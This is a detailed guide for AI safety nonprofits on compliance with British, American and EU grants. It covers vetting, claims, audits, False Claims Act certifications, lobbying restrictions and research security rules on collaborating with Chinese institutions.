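The Alignment Project checked every applicant's registration and finances, and also used Spotlight, the British government's automated tool for vetting grant applicants. According to the AI Security Institute (AISI), an application went no further if these checks suggested financial instability, a risk of fraud or ineligibility. Applicants outside Britain gave the registration number from their own country, and AISI encouraged them to add a DUNS number, an international business identifier, to speed up the process. A nonprofit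 with small reserves might help its case by including written commitments from its donors.

DSIT published its standard agreement for the grants it funds itself, so an applicant could ask a lawyer to read it before applying, although AISI would not usually negotiate. Grantees must have insurance, financial controls against fraud and bribery, and procedures for managing actual and perceived conflicts of interest.

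Conflicts of interest are common in AI safety, where a researcher may own shares in an AI company or be married to someone who works there. The example organisation could ask staff to declare such ties, and have someone else check their results when they test that company's models.

A nonprofit seeking an American federal grant first registers in SAM.gov, the government's database of the organisations it pays. Registration is free but can take weeks, and the nonprofit has to renew it every year. A nonprofit that only wants a subaward needs an identification number from SAM.gov but not the full registration. Some agencies also ask researchers to disclose foreign ties.

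Federal grantees need written purchasing procedures and written rules on conflicts of interest. The purchasing rules apply even to hiring an auditor. Under eCFR's *Audit Requirements*, the grantee must ask for the audit firm's peer review report and consider the firm's experience and staff as well as its price.

### Records and reports during the grant

AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* counts an employee's pay as a direct cost only if a "full audit trail" supports the time claimed. In practice, researchers should record their hours every week and have a manager approve them. American rules also require records of the work actually done, so the percentages in the original budget are not enough. If the example organisation claimed 50 days of a researcher's time at £400 a day and could not prove them, it might have to repay £20,000 from donations.

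The organisation should give the project its own code in the accounts, so that it is clear which invoices belong to the grant. The Alignment Project required a receipt or invoice for all travel spending. Equipment had to be used mainly for the project, and grantees had to deduct its resale value from their claim. If a £6,000 workstation would be worth £2,000 at the end of the project, the organisation could claim £4,000.

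Claims are due by the tenth working day of the following month, and DSIT can refuse to pay one that is late or incomplete. For the example organisation, each claim would be worth up to about £41,700, so someone other than the finance manager needs to be able to submit it during holidays.

The cost guidance bars grantees from using the money to petition for more funding, but the agreement lets them spend it on developing proposals for future research grants if DSIT's grant manager considers the award a research grant. A nonprofit should ask which rule applies, because a full application can cost thousands of pounds in staff time.

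Each month, the grantee reports its progress against agreed measures and DSIT reviews the grant, usually alongside the call with the research sponsor. After a review, DSIT can let the project continue as planned, ask for a plan to fix problems, redefine the measures, or increase or reduce the grant. The British government's template for such agreements, *Grant Funding Agreement* (2025), provides for an annual review. Monthly reviews give researchers more advice than annual ones, but take more time and make the funding less certain.

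DSIT can change the project's scope or the size of the grant after giving reasonable notice, but the grantee needs a written variation signed by both sides to change the project. A research sponsor's spoken agreement to test a newer AI model, for example, may not be enough. American grantees usually have more freedom to move money between budget headings, although on larger awards an agency can require approval for transfers totalling more than 10% of the budget. They also need permission to change the project's aims or replace its lead researcher.

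Some ways of covering a grant's shortfalls also need DSIT's consent. A grantee must tell DSIT about any other funding it seeks for the project, and DSIT can refuse to let it accept the money. This could include a donation for overhead that the grant does not cover. The grantee also needs written consent to borrow money in connection with the grant, so it would need to clear a credit line or a donor's loan with DSIT before relying on it.

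A lead organisation is also responsible for its partners' spending. If the example organisation passes £100,000 to another laboratory, and the laboratory spends £30,000 of it on things the grant does not cover, DSIT can demand the £30,000 from the example organisation, which then has to recover it from the laboratory. American grantees must assess each subrecipient's risk before passing on money, monitor its work and check that it gets any audit it is required to have. A nonprofit that leads a project therefore needs time to supervise its partners and a written agreement that lets it inspect their records.

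The agreement also gives DSIT a licence to "all material" that the grantee produces during the funding period, which DSIT may publish or sell to support other projects. Read literally, the licence covers work that donors paid for. A nonprofit that keeps some of its tests secret from AI developers should ask DSIT to confirm in writing that the licence excludes tests unrelated to the grant.

### More approvals under the proposed American rules

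American grantees would need permission for more of their spending under the rule OMB proposed in May 2026. Flood's *More Than 300 Proposed Changes To Federal Grant Rules* counts 323 changes. According to Lewis-Burke Associates' *OMB’s Uniform Guidance Revision* (2026), a grant could pay for a conference only if the agency had expressly approved it in the award. A researcher with a three-year grant would have to predict which conferences to attend. Grants would generally not pay journals' publication fees either.

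Agencies would also check for more kinds of risk before making an award, including whether an applicant belongs to organisations that "undermine public safety or national security" and whether it has a history of "questionable practices", such as plagiarism or studies that others could not replicate. The replication test could be unfair to AI researchers, because a company may withdraw or change the model they studied before anyone can repeat the work.

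At present, a lead organisation can agree a fixed price of up to $500,000 with a subrecipient if the agency approves. The proposed ban on fixed amount awards would largely end these arrangements too. Flood argues that the ban would make it much harder for small nonprofits to get federal money.

The temporary funding law that blocks the rule until 11 December 2026 passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). The same law kept the government open, so these votes do not measure support for the block alone. By mid-November, when Federal News Network's *Congress needs to decide whether it’ll continue to block the administration’s planned* (2026) appeared, Congress had not decided whether to extend the block. Two days later, AIBS's *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* (2026)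 urged biologists to write to their representatives.

### Audits in Britain, the United States and the EU

| Funder | When the organisation needs an outside audit or certificate | How long it normally keeps records |
|---|---|---|
| DSIT, under the Alignment Project | Every year, whatever the size of the grant | 7 years |
| US federal agencies | When it spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year | 3 years after the final financial report |
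| Horizon Europe, actual-cost grants | When its claimed EU contribution reaches €430,000 | 5 years after the final payment |

Within six months of the end of its financial year, a DSIT grantee must provide independent evidence that it spent the money on the project. This can be audited accounts that show the grant separately, or audited accounts with an auditor's certificate. The example organisation probably has its accounts audited already, so the extra work should be modest. A smaller nonprofit might need its first audit because of a £50,000 grant, although it can use the grant to pay the auditor to certify how it spent the money. DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, can also carry out their own audits for up to seven years after the agreement ends.

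The annual federal spending at which an American organization needs a Single Audit rose from $750,000 to $1 million for financial years starting on or after 1 October 2024, according to the Federal Audit Clearinghouse's *Is my organization required to conduct a Single Audit*. Topos Institute had $871,304 of government income in the year to September 2023. Spending that much federal money in a year would require a Single Audit under the old threshold but not under the new one.

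Whether an organisation needs an audit depends on how much federal money it spends in a year, including money it passes on to partners. If a federal grant covered the full $670,000 cost of the example organisation's project, that project alone would not require an audit, but two such projects in the same financial year would. If the second project started halfway through the year, total federal spending would be about $1,005,000, and an audit would still be required. If it started a month later, the total would be about $949,000, and the organisation would be exempt that year.

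Subawards count towards the Single Audit threshold, but payments for services sold to a federal grantee do not. A nonprofit that sells model evaluations to a university can therefore earn more than the threshold from a federally funded project without needing a Single Audit. The requirement does not apply to companies, including Apollo Research, which is now one. Exempt organisations must still keep their records available in case federal officials ask to see them.

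eCFR's *Standards and scope of audit* requires the auditor to examine the whole organisation, not just the federal project. For the main federal programmes, the auditor also tests whether the organisation followed the rules and whether its internal controls would catch mistakes. For example, an auditor might trace a sample of salary charges back to timesheets and payslips.

An organisation with research awards from a single agency can ask for a narrower audit of those awards alone, but the agency has to agree in advance. This could suit a safety nonprofit that has only NSF money.

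Audit fees vary with the number of awards and the state of the accounts. If a Single Audit added $25,000 to the example organisation's usual audit bill, that would be 2.5% of its federal spending at the $1 million threshold and 0.5% at $5 million. Federal grants can pay a fair share of the cost of a required audit.

When an auditor finds a problem, the organisation must write a plan to correct it, and the next auditor checks whether the problem was fixed. The agency normally decides within six months whether the organisation has to repay any money. It can also demand more detailed claims, withhold payments or, in serious cases, end the award. Audit reports are public, so a bad finding may also worry other funders. One unsigned timesheet is unlikely to do lasting damage, but the same problem two years in a row suggests that nobody is managing the grant.

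Horizon Europe's equivalent is a certificate on the financial statements, in which an independent auditor confirms that the costs a partner claimed are genuine and eligible. The example organisation would need one for a €575,000 actual-cost grant but not for a lump-sum grant.

### Certifications and the False Claims Act

In January 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to add two terms to every federal grant. The grantee has to certify that it runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that break federal anti-discrimination law. It also has to agree that obeying this law is "material" to the government's decision to pay.

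The word "material" matters because of the False Claims Act, which penalizes people who knowingly make false claims for government money. The government normally has to show that a false statement was material, meaning important enough to affect payment. A grantee that has already agreed that its statements are material will find it harder to argue otherwise. "Knowingly" covers recklessness but not honest mistakes. A former employee can also sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered.

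The penalties could ruin a small nonprofit. The government can recover three times its loss, plus more than $14,000 for each false claim. Suppose the example organisation offered a fellowship only to women and signed the certification without taking legal advice. A court might find the fellowship unlawful and the organisation reckless. If it treated the whole $670,000 grant as the government's loss, damages would be about $2 million, or three-quarters of the organisation's yearly spending. Twelve monthly claims would add at least $168,000. The organisation could argue that the real loss was far smaller, because the government got the research it paid for, but even a successful defence would be expensive.

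The order does not list the programmes it considers unlawful, so a cautious nonprofit may drop some that are legal. The EU may require an organisation that also wants Horizon money to have a gender equality plan. Such a plan does not necessarily break American law, but a lawyer should check any part that treats applicants or staff differently by sex. OMB's proposed rule would write the administration's restrictions on DEI into the general grant regulations, according to Lewis-Burke Associates.

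The False Claims Act also covers ordinary grant fraud, such as inventing hours on a timesheet. For most safety nonprofits, good time records are probably as important a protection as legal advice on the certification.

### What compliance costs in staff time

In a 2018 survey by the Federal Demonstration Partnership, an association of American agencies and research institutions, researchers leading federal projects said administrative work took about 44% of their research time. The figure includes time spent writing proposals, and university researchers usually have a grants office to help them, so it is only a rough guide to the burden on a small nonprofit.

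The table gives an estimate for the example organisation, assuming a 12-month grant on DSIT's terms, three researchers and no outside partners.

| Task | Working days |
|---|---|
| Initial checks, signing and setting up the accounts | 8 |
| 12 monthly claims, at one day each | 12 |
| 12 progress reports and sponsor calls, at a day and a half each | 18 |
| Timesheets | 5 |
| Yearly audit | 4 |
| Final report and last claim | 8 |
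| **Total** | **55** |

At £400 a day, this costs £22,000, or 4.4% of the project's full cost. It would use 44% of the £50,000 that the Alignment Project's simplest option pays for overhead, though the organisation could charge some of the researchers' reporting time as a direct cost.

Quarterly claims and reports would reduce the total to 35 days, but the organisation would need about £83,000 more cash to cover the wait for payment. An organisation with good reserves might prefer to save the time, while one with little cash would do better to accept the monthly paperwork.

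A £50,000 grant lasting five months would still take about 35 days of work on the same assumptions, at a cost of £14,000, or 28% of the grant. The real figure may be lower, because the AI Security Institute promised that reporting would be proportionate to a project's length and value.

A dedicated grants manager could take over perhaps 44 of the 55 days, since researchers would still have to fill in timesheets and talk to the sponsor. This would save £17,600 per grant. If the manager cost £60,000 a year, the organisation would need four £500,000 grants at once, together equal to its entire current spending, to justify the post. A half-time manager at £30,000 would pay off with two. In the United States, two grants of this size would also be enough to require a Single Audit, so that is a sensible point to hire someone. Hiring earlier may be worthwhile if researchers would otherwise do the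 work, since their time may be worth more to the organisation than £400 a day.

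## Limits on lobbying by grant recipients

A nonprofit that takes a government grant can usually still lobby using money from other sources. This matters in AI safety, where one organisation may test AI models and also campaign for laws about them.

People often confuse two kinds of rule. A spending rule limits how the grant may be spent, while a recipient rule limits what the organisation may do with all its money, including donations. Under a spending rule, the example organisation could use a donor's money to lobby for an AI bill while a grant paid for its research. A recipient rule might make it choose between lobbying for the bill and taking the grant.

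Most American rules on lobbying by grantees restrict only the use of federal money and leave grantees free to lobby with their own, according to the Congressional Research Service's *“Political” Activities of Private Recipients of Federal Grants or Contracts* (2010). A law that made grantees give up that freedom would face serious obstacles under the First Amendment.

| American rule | What it restricts | Does it limit lobbying with donations? |
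|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidance | Charging lobbying to a federal grant | No |
| Byrd Amendment | Using federal money to influence who gets federal awards | No, but grantees must disclose some of it |
| Bar on 501(c)(4) organisations that lobby | Receiving federal grants or loans | Yes |
| Tax law for 501(c)(3) charities | Making lobbying a "substantial part" of their activities | Yes, with or without a grant |

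### What counts as lobbying in the United States

Under the Uniform Guidance, a nonprofit cannot charge lobbying costs to a federal grant, either directly or through overhead. The ban covers attempts to influence federal or state bills by contacting legislators or their staff, by publicity, or by urging the public to join a campaign. A grant also cannot pay for work on elections or political parties.

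The cost of attending a committee hearing or analysing a bill is also unallowable if the organisation does it in knowing preparation for lobbying. For example, a grant for research on testing might cover a balanced report comparing the testing requirements in three AI bills, but not a memo comparing them to help a colleague persuade a senator to support one of the bills.

The rules make several exceptions, including:

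- nonpartisan analysis, study or research
- discussion of broad social and economic problems
- technical advice that a legislator has asked for
- factual testimony or letters about the funded work, if a legislator, committee or staff member made a documented request and the information is easy to supply.

The rule for travel to testify is stricter. The grant can pay for the trip only if the testimony is for a scheduled congressional hearing and the committee's chair or senior minority member requested it in writing. If a congressional office invites a researcher informally by phone, the organisation should therefore ask for this written request before booking a flight.

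Work that falls under an exception does not count as lobbying, but its cost must still belong to the funded project. A grant for research on adversarial attacks, for example, would not normally pay for a study of AI and jobs, even a nonpartisan one.

Contact with federal agencies is less restricted. Recipients cannot use grant money to try to influence an award or regulation "on any basis other than the merit", but they should be able to use it for a technical comment on a draft NIST standard if the comment is part of the project.

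Congress also bans the use of federal money for "publicity or propaganda" about pending bills. The Congressional Research Service describes two cases in which the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, applied the ban. In the first, a Los Angeles transport authority broke the ban by using grant money for a newsletter that urged readers to write to Congress in support of its funding. In the second, the Department of Transportation put up displays about airbags while Congress was considering the subject, which was lawful because the displays did not ask anyone to contact Congress. The airbag case offers nonprofits little protection, because the Uniform Guidance separately bars grant spending on publicity meant to influence a bill.

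### Lobbying for the grant itself

The Byrd Amendment, a 1989 law that appears in the U.S. Code as *Limitation on use of appropriated funds to influence certain Federal contracting*, bars grantees from using federal funds to pay anyone to influence an agency or Congress over the award, renewal or modification of a grant. They can use those funds to pay staff or consultants for professional and technical help in preparing an application, unless a particular grant's cost rules exclude this.

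Applicants for grants above $100,000 must certify that they have not made and will not make a prohibited payment, and must name any registered lobbyist who has made contacts for them about that grant. Subrecipients file the same declaration with the organisation that passes on the money. The statute sets a penalty of $10,000 to $100,000 for each prohibited payment or missing declaration, which could exceed what a small nonprofit spent on the lobbyist.

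Lobbying by regular employees does not trigger this disclosure. If the example organisation's director asked a senator to support its NSF application, the organisation would have to use donations to pay for the director's time, but it would not have to disclose the lobbying. If an outside lobbyist made the same request, the organisation would have to name that person. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Byrd Amendment presumes that an organisation paid for lobbying with private money if it had enough to cover the expense, as a nonprofit funded mainly by donors usually would.

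### Organisations that cannot receive a grant

Section 501(c)(4) organisations are nonprofits that promote social welfare, and tax law lets them lobby much more freely than charities. But a 501(c)(4) that lobbies cannot receive a federal award, grant or loan, according to the U.S. Senate's *Exempt Organizations*. The bar applies to the organisation itself, so it holds even if donors paid for all the lobbying.

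The bar does not cover contracts, because Congress removed the word "contract" from the law in 1996, according to the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Exempt organizations* (2024). A 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI regulation could therefore still sell AI model testing to a federal agency.

An organisation that wants both grants and unrestricted lobbying can divide the work between two legal entities. A 501(c)(3) charity applies for grants and does the research, while an affiliated 501(c)(4) lobbies with its own money. The two need separate accounts, and the charity cannot use the grant to pay the affiliate's staff or rent. This is a lot of administration for a nonprofit with 12 staff if only one of them works on legislation, for a few weeks a year.

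A charity can do a fair amount of lobbying without an affiliate. The Congressional Research Service's *Lobbying Regulations on Non-Profit Organizations* explains that lobbying must not become a "substantial part" of the charity's activities. Advocacy directed at government agencies generally doesn't count as lobbying under the tax code, according to Graham's *Federal Funding*, an article for the Alliance for Justice, which advises nonprofits on advocacy. So a charity could comment often on proposed AI regulations without coming closer to the tax limit.

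### Proposed American changes

OMB's proposed rewrite of the grant rules (Federal Register, 2026) would also stop grants from paying for "issue advocacy or public messaging" on policy positions unrelated to the award's objectives, or for attempts to influence a state's executive branch on unrelated matters. According to EducationCounsel's *Overview & FAQs of OMB’s Proposed Regulations on Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), grantees could still pay for these activities with their own money.

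The change might matter less than it seems, because research grants already rarely pay for unrelated campaigning. Advocacy based on the funded research would be harder to classify. If a team found that a safeguard fails easily and wrote a blog post calling for mandatory testing, an official might accept the finding as part of the project but reject the recommendation as issue advocacy. A cautious organisation could have its policy staff write the recommendation separately, using a donor's money.

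Congress is blocking the rule, but AIBS reports that some agencies are trying to write parts of it into their own policies. NSF's draft guidance, however, no longer includes the provisions that rested solely on OMB's proposal.

The General Services Administration, which runs SAM.gov, has proposed a new certification for applicants. According to EducationCounsel, it would restrict some conduct even outside federally funded programmes. The proposal concerns subjects such as diversity and immigration, not lobbying on AI, and was still pending in June 2026.

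### Britain's anti-advocacy clause

The Alignment Project does not pay for lobbying, whether by an outside firm or by the grantee's own staff. Its definition of lobbying covers activities intended to influence Parliament, the government, political activity, legislation or regulation. The cost guidance also excludes petitioning for more funding and helping one part of government challenge another on a subject unrelated to the fund. For instance, a nonprofit could not charge the grant for helping a local council oppose a ministry's plans for data centres.

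The ban on trying to influence the government is probably not meant to restrict safety research, but read literally it could cover a great deal of it, because AISI is part of the government and wants to use the results. Unlike the American rules, the fund's cost guidance lists no exceptions for nonpartisan research or testimony on request.

The wording comes from an older dispute. In 2012 the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, argued that charities were using public money to lobby the government for policies the public had not asked for. In February 2016 the Cabinet Office announced a clause for all new government grants that would bar recipients from using the money to try to influence Parliament, government or political parties. Charities objected, as did scientists, who feared it would stop publicly funded researchers from giving ministers unwelcome advice. The government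 paused the clause that April, shortly before it was due to take effect, and replaced it in December with general standards for grants.

The later standards still exclude paid lobbying but are clearer about what grants can support. The government's template grant agreement lets recipients use grant money to give evidence to select committees, answer relevant consultations and offer independent, evidence-based advice, if this serves the funded project. Before spending its grant on such work, an Alignment Project grantee should check whether its own agreement contains these exceptions, and ask DSIT for written confirmation if it does not.

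### The European dispute over campaigning NGOs

The EU argument began with environmental groups, some of which receive operating grants from the LIFE programme. An operating grant supports an organisation's work for a year rather than a single research project. The organisation's work plan is attached to the grant agreement, and some of these plans included lobbying members of the European Parliament.

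Centre-right members of the European Parliament accused the Commission of paying NGOs to lobby for its policies. In January 2025 the budget commissioner, Piotr Serafin, told Parliament that it had been inappropriate for some departments to sign agreements that obliged NGOs to lobby its members. In April the Commission acknowledged that some work programmes had contained undue lobbying. It had issued guidance in May 2024 against including such activities in funding agreements. The NGOs' defenders answered that companies spend far more on lobbying, and that public funding helps other interests to be heard.

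The European Court of Auditors reported in April 2025 that information about EU funding for NGOs was incomplete and hard to follow. The European Parliament later agreed to set up a working group to examine the funding.

The Commission's response left NGOs free to lobby with other money. It should have little direct effect on Horizon research partners, because Horizon grants pay for agreed research tasks, not a year's general work. However, a safety nonprofit that includes policy work in a proposal would do better to promise a public report on its findings than meetings to win votes for an amendment.

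### A technical team and a policy team

Suppose the example organisation has an American grant for its £500,000 technical project. A donor covers all £200,000 of its policy team's annual pay and other direct costs. The policy team wants Congress to amend an AI bill to require developers to test their models before release.

The two teams can share an office and still account for their costs separately. The grant pays for the technical team to publish its test results, and the policy team can quote them in a letter to Congress at no further cost to the grant. If a technical researcher paid £400 a day spends four days helping to draft the amendment, the organisation charges the policy budget £1,600 for pay plus 25% for overhead, a total of £2,000.

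Mistakes are easiest to make when allocating overhead. The organisation has £400,000 of indirect costs and £1.6 million of direct costs, including £200,000 for the policy team. The policy team uses the office and the payroll service, so it must bear its share of those costs. The table shows how much overhead the technical project, which has £400,000 of direct costs, would be charged under three treatments.

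| How the organisation treats the policy team's £200,000 | Indirect cost rate | Overhead charged to the technical project |
|---|---|---|
| As a separate activity that bears its share of overhead | £400,000 ÷ £1.6 million = 25% | £100,000 |
| Left out of the calculation | £400,000 ÷ £1.4 million = 28.6% | About £114,300 |
| As part of overhead | £600,000 ÷ £1.4 million = 42.9% | About £171,400 |

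Only the 25% rate is correct. If the organisation left the policy team out of the calculation, the grant would pay about £14,300 of the team's share of rent and accounting. If it counted the team as overhead, the grant would pay for some of the team's lobbying.

If the director costs £100,000 a year and spends a tenth of their time on the bill, £10,000 of that cost also has to move from overhead to the policy budget. The overhead rate then falls to about 24.2%, and the technical project's overhead falls to about £96,900.

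An organisation that negotiates its American overhead rate must list its lobbying costs separately in each year's proposal and certify that it has followed the rules. It does not need a special lobbying log for an employee who spends 25% or less of their paid hours in a month on lobbying, provided that it has not materially misstated its costs in the past five years. It still needs ordinary time records for the grant, so the simplest solution is a single timesheet with a code for lobbying.

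### Does public money make nonprofits quieter?

Even a nonprofit that keeps perfect accounts may hesitate to criticise the government that funds it. Research on other kinds of nonprofit has found only limited evidence of this.

*Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz, 2004) found that organisations with government funding were at least as politically active as others. It used a national survey of American religious congregations and a study that followed nonprofits in Minneapolis and Saint Paul over several years. Neumayr, Schneider and Meyer (2015) surveyed Austrian nonprofits and also found no sign that public funding reduced advocacy.

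By contrast, Schmid, Bar and Nirel (2008) found less political activity among Israeli social service nonprofits that depended more on money from local authorities. This may be because a local authority is close to the nonprofits it funds and hard to replace as a funder, while a national agency may hardly notice what a grantee says.

None of these studies assigned grants at random. Organisations that are good at dealing with officials may win more grants and also lobby more, which could hide any tendency of grants to discourage lobbying. Counting activities also misses changes in what nonprofits ask for. Mosley (2012) interviewed managers of homelessness charities in Chicago and found that government funding gave them a strong motive to advocate, but largely to protect their funding and promote their organisations, and less to change policy for their clients.

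That finding may be the most worrying one for a safety nonprofit, which could meet officials more often after winning a grant but spend those meetings on the next funding round instead of on flaws in the government's AI policy. Paying the policy team from donations protects its budget if the grant ends, but the director still has to be willing to let the team publish criticism while a renewal is pending.

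## Research security rules and foreign collaborators

Research security rules are meant to keep foreign governments from exploiting publicly funded research, for example by secretly paying a scientist to pass on unpublished results. They matter to AI safety nonprofits because many employ people in several countries and some hold talks with Chinese scientists. A nonprofit can usually use donations to continue such talks, but it may have to keep some of the people involved off its U.S. government grants.

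### What American funders ask researchers

In January 2021 President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 33, which required federal agencies to collect standard information about researchers' outside interests. Applicants now list their other positions, paid or unpaid, and all other support for their research. A safety researcher would have to list both a foundation grant and a visiting post in Singapore. The memorandum also requires institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding to run a research security programme, but the example organisation is far below that level.

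The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 bars people in "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from federally funded research. These are, roughly, programmes in which a body in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea offers a researcher pay, a title or other benefits in return for something improper, such as handing over intellectual property without permission or hiding the arrangement. The act still allows publishing and conferences for the open exchange of scientific information, unless an institution or programme on a Defense Department list funds, organises or manages them.

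NSF tightened its rules in December 2025. The University of Utah's *NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplements* explains that NSF may now assess a project's security risks, and that institutions must keep supporting documents for all senior and key personnel. These people must also complete training on subjects such as foreign influence and disclosure. The training is short, so a small nonprofit will find it harder to keep track of everyone's outside ties, especially those of a remote contractor who works for several clients.

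These rules are about ties, not citizenship. A Chinese citizen who works only for the example organisation may have nothing unusual to disclose, while an American who hides a post at a Chinese university could lose a grant. (AI Forge, which limits project leadership to US citizens and permanent residents, is stricter.)

Defence funders also review the foreign ties of key researchers, and can require changes or reject a proposal. Researchers on defence projects have to stop using technology from companies on the Department of War's list of Chinese military companies, including equipment they already own. The department added about 188 entities to the list in June 2026, according to Michigan State University's *Updated DoD/DoW §1260H List* (2026). Many safety researchers experiment on Chinese AI models because anyone can download them. A nonprofit planning to do this on a defence grant should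 check whether the developer is on the list, and ask whether a downloaded model counts as the company's technology.

### NSF's planned ban

In July 2026, NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* announced a stricter policy. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* that NSF had considered such collaborations case by case. NSF now considers that approach insufficient for organisations on US restricted-party lists.

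NSF's money could not pay for research in collaboration with a listed organisation or its employees. Throughout the award, senior and key personnel also could not hold a position with a listed organisation or receive research support from one. The ban on positions would apply even to an unpaid post unrelated to the funded project.

When submitting a proposal, applicants would have to certify that they comply with NSF's ban. The law firm Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks* warns that a breach could lead to liability under the False Claims Act. NSF tied the ban to new grant guidance for the 2027 fiscal year, which was still a draft in early December 2026.

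The ban would draw on 12 lists, according to Ohio State University's *NSF announces intent to prohibit funds used on select restricted party lists*. The University of California, San Francisco points out that the government created these lists for different purposes and that their legal effects differ. The Commerce Department's Entity List, for example, restricts exports to the organisations on it, but does not in itself forbid writing a paper with them.

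It is unclear how much Chinese research the ban would cover. It would apply to "nearly all Chinese research institutions", according to a report reposted in SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. But the lists do not appear to name Tsinghua, Peking, Fudan, Shanghai Jiao Tong or Zhejiang universities as whole institutions, according to 凤凰网's *多所中国高校被封杀，将禁止几乎所有科研合作！美国再出新规* (2026), a Chinese news report. Several of these universities are important in AI, so the ban may leave more room for AI safety work than the first report suggests. A nonprofit would still need to check whether a particular laboratory is listed separately.

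Congress could also put a similar ban into law through the *Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act*, a Senate bill that would stop researchers from using federal awards to collaborate with listed organisations.

### What the May 2026 proposal would add

The government-wide rule that OMB proposed in May 2026, which is not in force, would forbid grantees to spend federal money on a "collaboration, agreement, program, or activity" with a covered foreign country or entity. It defines both broadly:

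- Covered countries include any that US law designates as a foreign adversary or a "country of particular concern", or subjects to security-related sanctions or restrictions.
- Covered entities include anything such a country owns or controls, organisations on certain federal lists, and organisations affiliated with its military, intelligence or security services.

China is a designated foreign adversary and Tsinghua is a state university, so the rule would probably cover Tsinghua even though NSF's lists may not. The phrase "country of particular concern" could also extend the ban to some U.S. partner countries. The State Department uses it for countries that severely violate religious freedom, which have included Saudi Arabia and Pakistan.

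The ban would apply to travel and overhead as well as research costs. An agency could make an exception if its head or a designee decided that the activity posed no risk to national security and was in the national interest. OMB states that grantees could still pay for foreign collaborations with non-federal money.

A separate "domestic-first" provision would generally limit research awards to organisations formed under American law. A British nonprofit could still be a subrecipient or contractor of an American one, but the agency would have to decide that any work done abroad was justified and in the national interest, considering whether the same expertise was reasonably available in the United States. An American nonprofit that wanted to pay a contractor in Toronto from its grant would therefore need to explain why that person was the right choice.

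NSF's earlier draft guidance also followed OMB's proposal, but NSF has dropped that plan for now, according to *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026).

### Talks with Chinese scientists

The nonprofit Safe AI Forum runs the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which bring together leading scientists from China and the West to discuss the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened the dialogues with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, both of Tsinghua. Participants met in England in 2023 and in Beijing in March 2024, where they proposed that no AI system should be allowed to do certain things, such as copy itself without human approval.

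The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) co-hosted the 2024 meeting. A year later the Commerce Department put BAAI on its Entity List. A nonprofit can therefore organise an event with an unlisted partner that is added to the list before the next one.

The table shows how the two American proposals would treat some typical activities.

| Activity | NSF's planned ban | OMB's proposed rule |
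|---|---|---|
| Talks with Chinese scientists, paid for by donors | Allowed, but key researchers could not accept research support from a listed host | Allowed |
| Grant-funded paper with a scientist at an unlisted Chinese state university | Allowed | Banned without an exception |
| Grant-funded paper with a scientist at BAAI | Banned | Banned without an exception |
| Key researcher's unpaid post at a listed university | Banned during the award | Allowed if no federal money supports it |
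| Canadian contractor working on the grant from Toronto | Not affected | Allowed if the agency considers it justified |

Under NIH's *Reminder* (2026), foreign travel for consultation does not count as a "foreign component" of a project, but most co-authorship with a researcher abroad does, even if no grant money leaves the US. By this standard, a grantee could visit Beijing to discuss published work, but would have to report a joint paper that came out of the visit. NSF may apply a different standard, so a nonprofit should ask its funder for a written answer before agreeing to write the paper.

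### Keeping grants and dialogues apart

NSF's planned ban applies to individual researchers, so separate budgets would not be enough. The example organisation could name three technical researchers on its grant and have someone else run its talks with China. If one person had to do both, they should turn down honorary titles and free computing from listed institutions, and have a donor pay for travel.

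The dialogue programme must also bear its share of overhead, such as rent and accounting, just as a policy team must. If a donor paid £100,000 a year for the programme's direct costs and the organisation left the programme out of its overhead calculation, the technical project's grant would cover about £6,700 of the programme's overhead. Under OMB's proposal, this could be a prohibited use of federal money if the programme involved covered institutions. The donor should therefore pay the programme's overhead as well as its direct costs.

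The organisation should also keep the grant's unpublished results, code and test questions out of the talks. Sharing slides of published papers is much safer than giving access to the project's files. Export controls may restrict some technical material regardless of who pays for the meeting.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) advises grantees to list current and planned international collaborations, including those that receive no direct federal funding. A small nonprofit could keep this list in a spreadsheet, with each person's outside posts and each partner's ownership, and check it against the government lists before submitting a proposal or signing an agreement. It should check again during the grant, because NSF would make organisations responsible for finding prohibited activities before spending NSF money.

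A separate legal entity for the dialogues would make the accounts clearer, but it would not solve the problem of a researcher who works for both entities and holds a post at a listed institution.

### Britain and the European Union

British research security relies more on judgement. The government's "Trusted Research" guidance advises researchers to find out who owns and funds a partner, whether the work could have a military use, and how much access the partner needs. It does not impose a blanket ban on work with Chinese institutions. The law adds firmer limits, including export controls and a requirement that some foreign researchers in sensitive technical subjects get a certificate before they apply for a visa.

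Funders also have their own due diligence requirements. The Systemic AI Safety Grants, for example, made the British organisation responsible for vetting its foreign partners. Anti-money-laundering checks cover who controls an organisation and where its money comes from. A nonprofit with a large foreign donor who gives through an intermediary should have documents ready that show where the money came from, since an unexplained source could delay a grant even if the research raises no concern.

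Many of the EU's restrictions limit who may join a project. Recent Horizon Europe work programmes have barred organisations established in China from innovation actions in any role, even as unpaid partners. The Commission's limits on foreign-controlled organisations in sensitive topics can also affect European nonprofits. Control can come through money as well as ownership, so a nonprofit that gets nearly all its income from one American foundation may have to show that the foundation does not direct its work. These rules do not stop a Horizon partner from attending a donor-funded dialogue in Beijing.

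### Are the American rules too broad?

There is a strong case for disclosing foreign ties, because a funder that does not know about them cannot judge whether they affect the research. In 2021 a jury convicted Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist with federal research funding, of lying to investigators about his paid ties to a Chinese university and talent programme. CBS News reported in July 2026 that American universities had received millions of dollars from foreign entities on U.S. government watch lists. The payments alone do not show that anyone passed on sensitive research, but they help to explain why officials want to know more.

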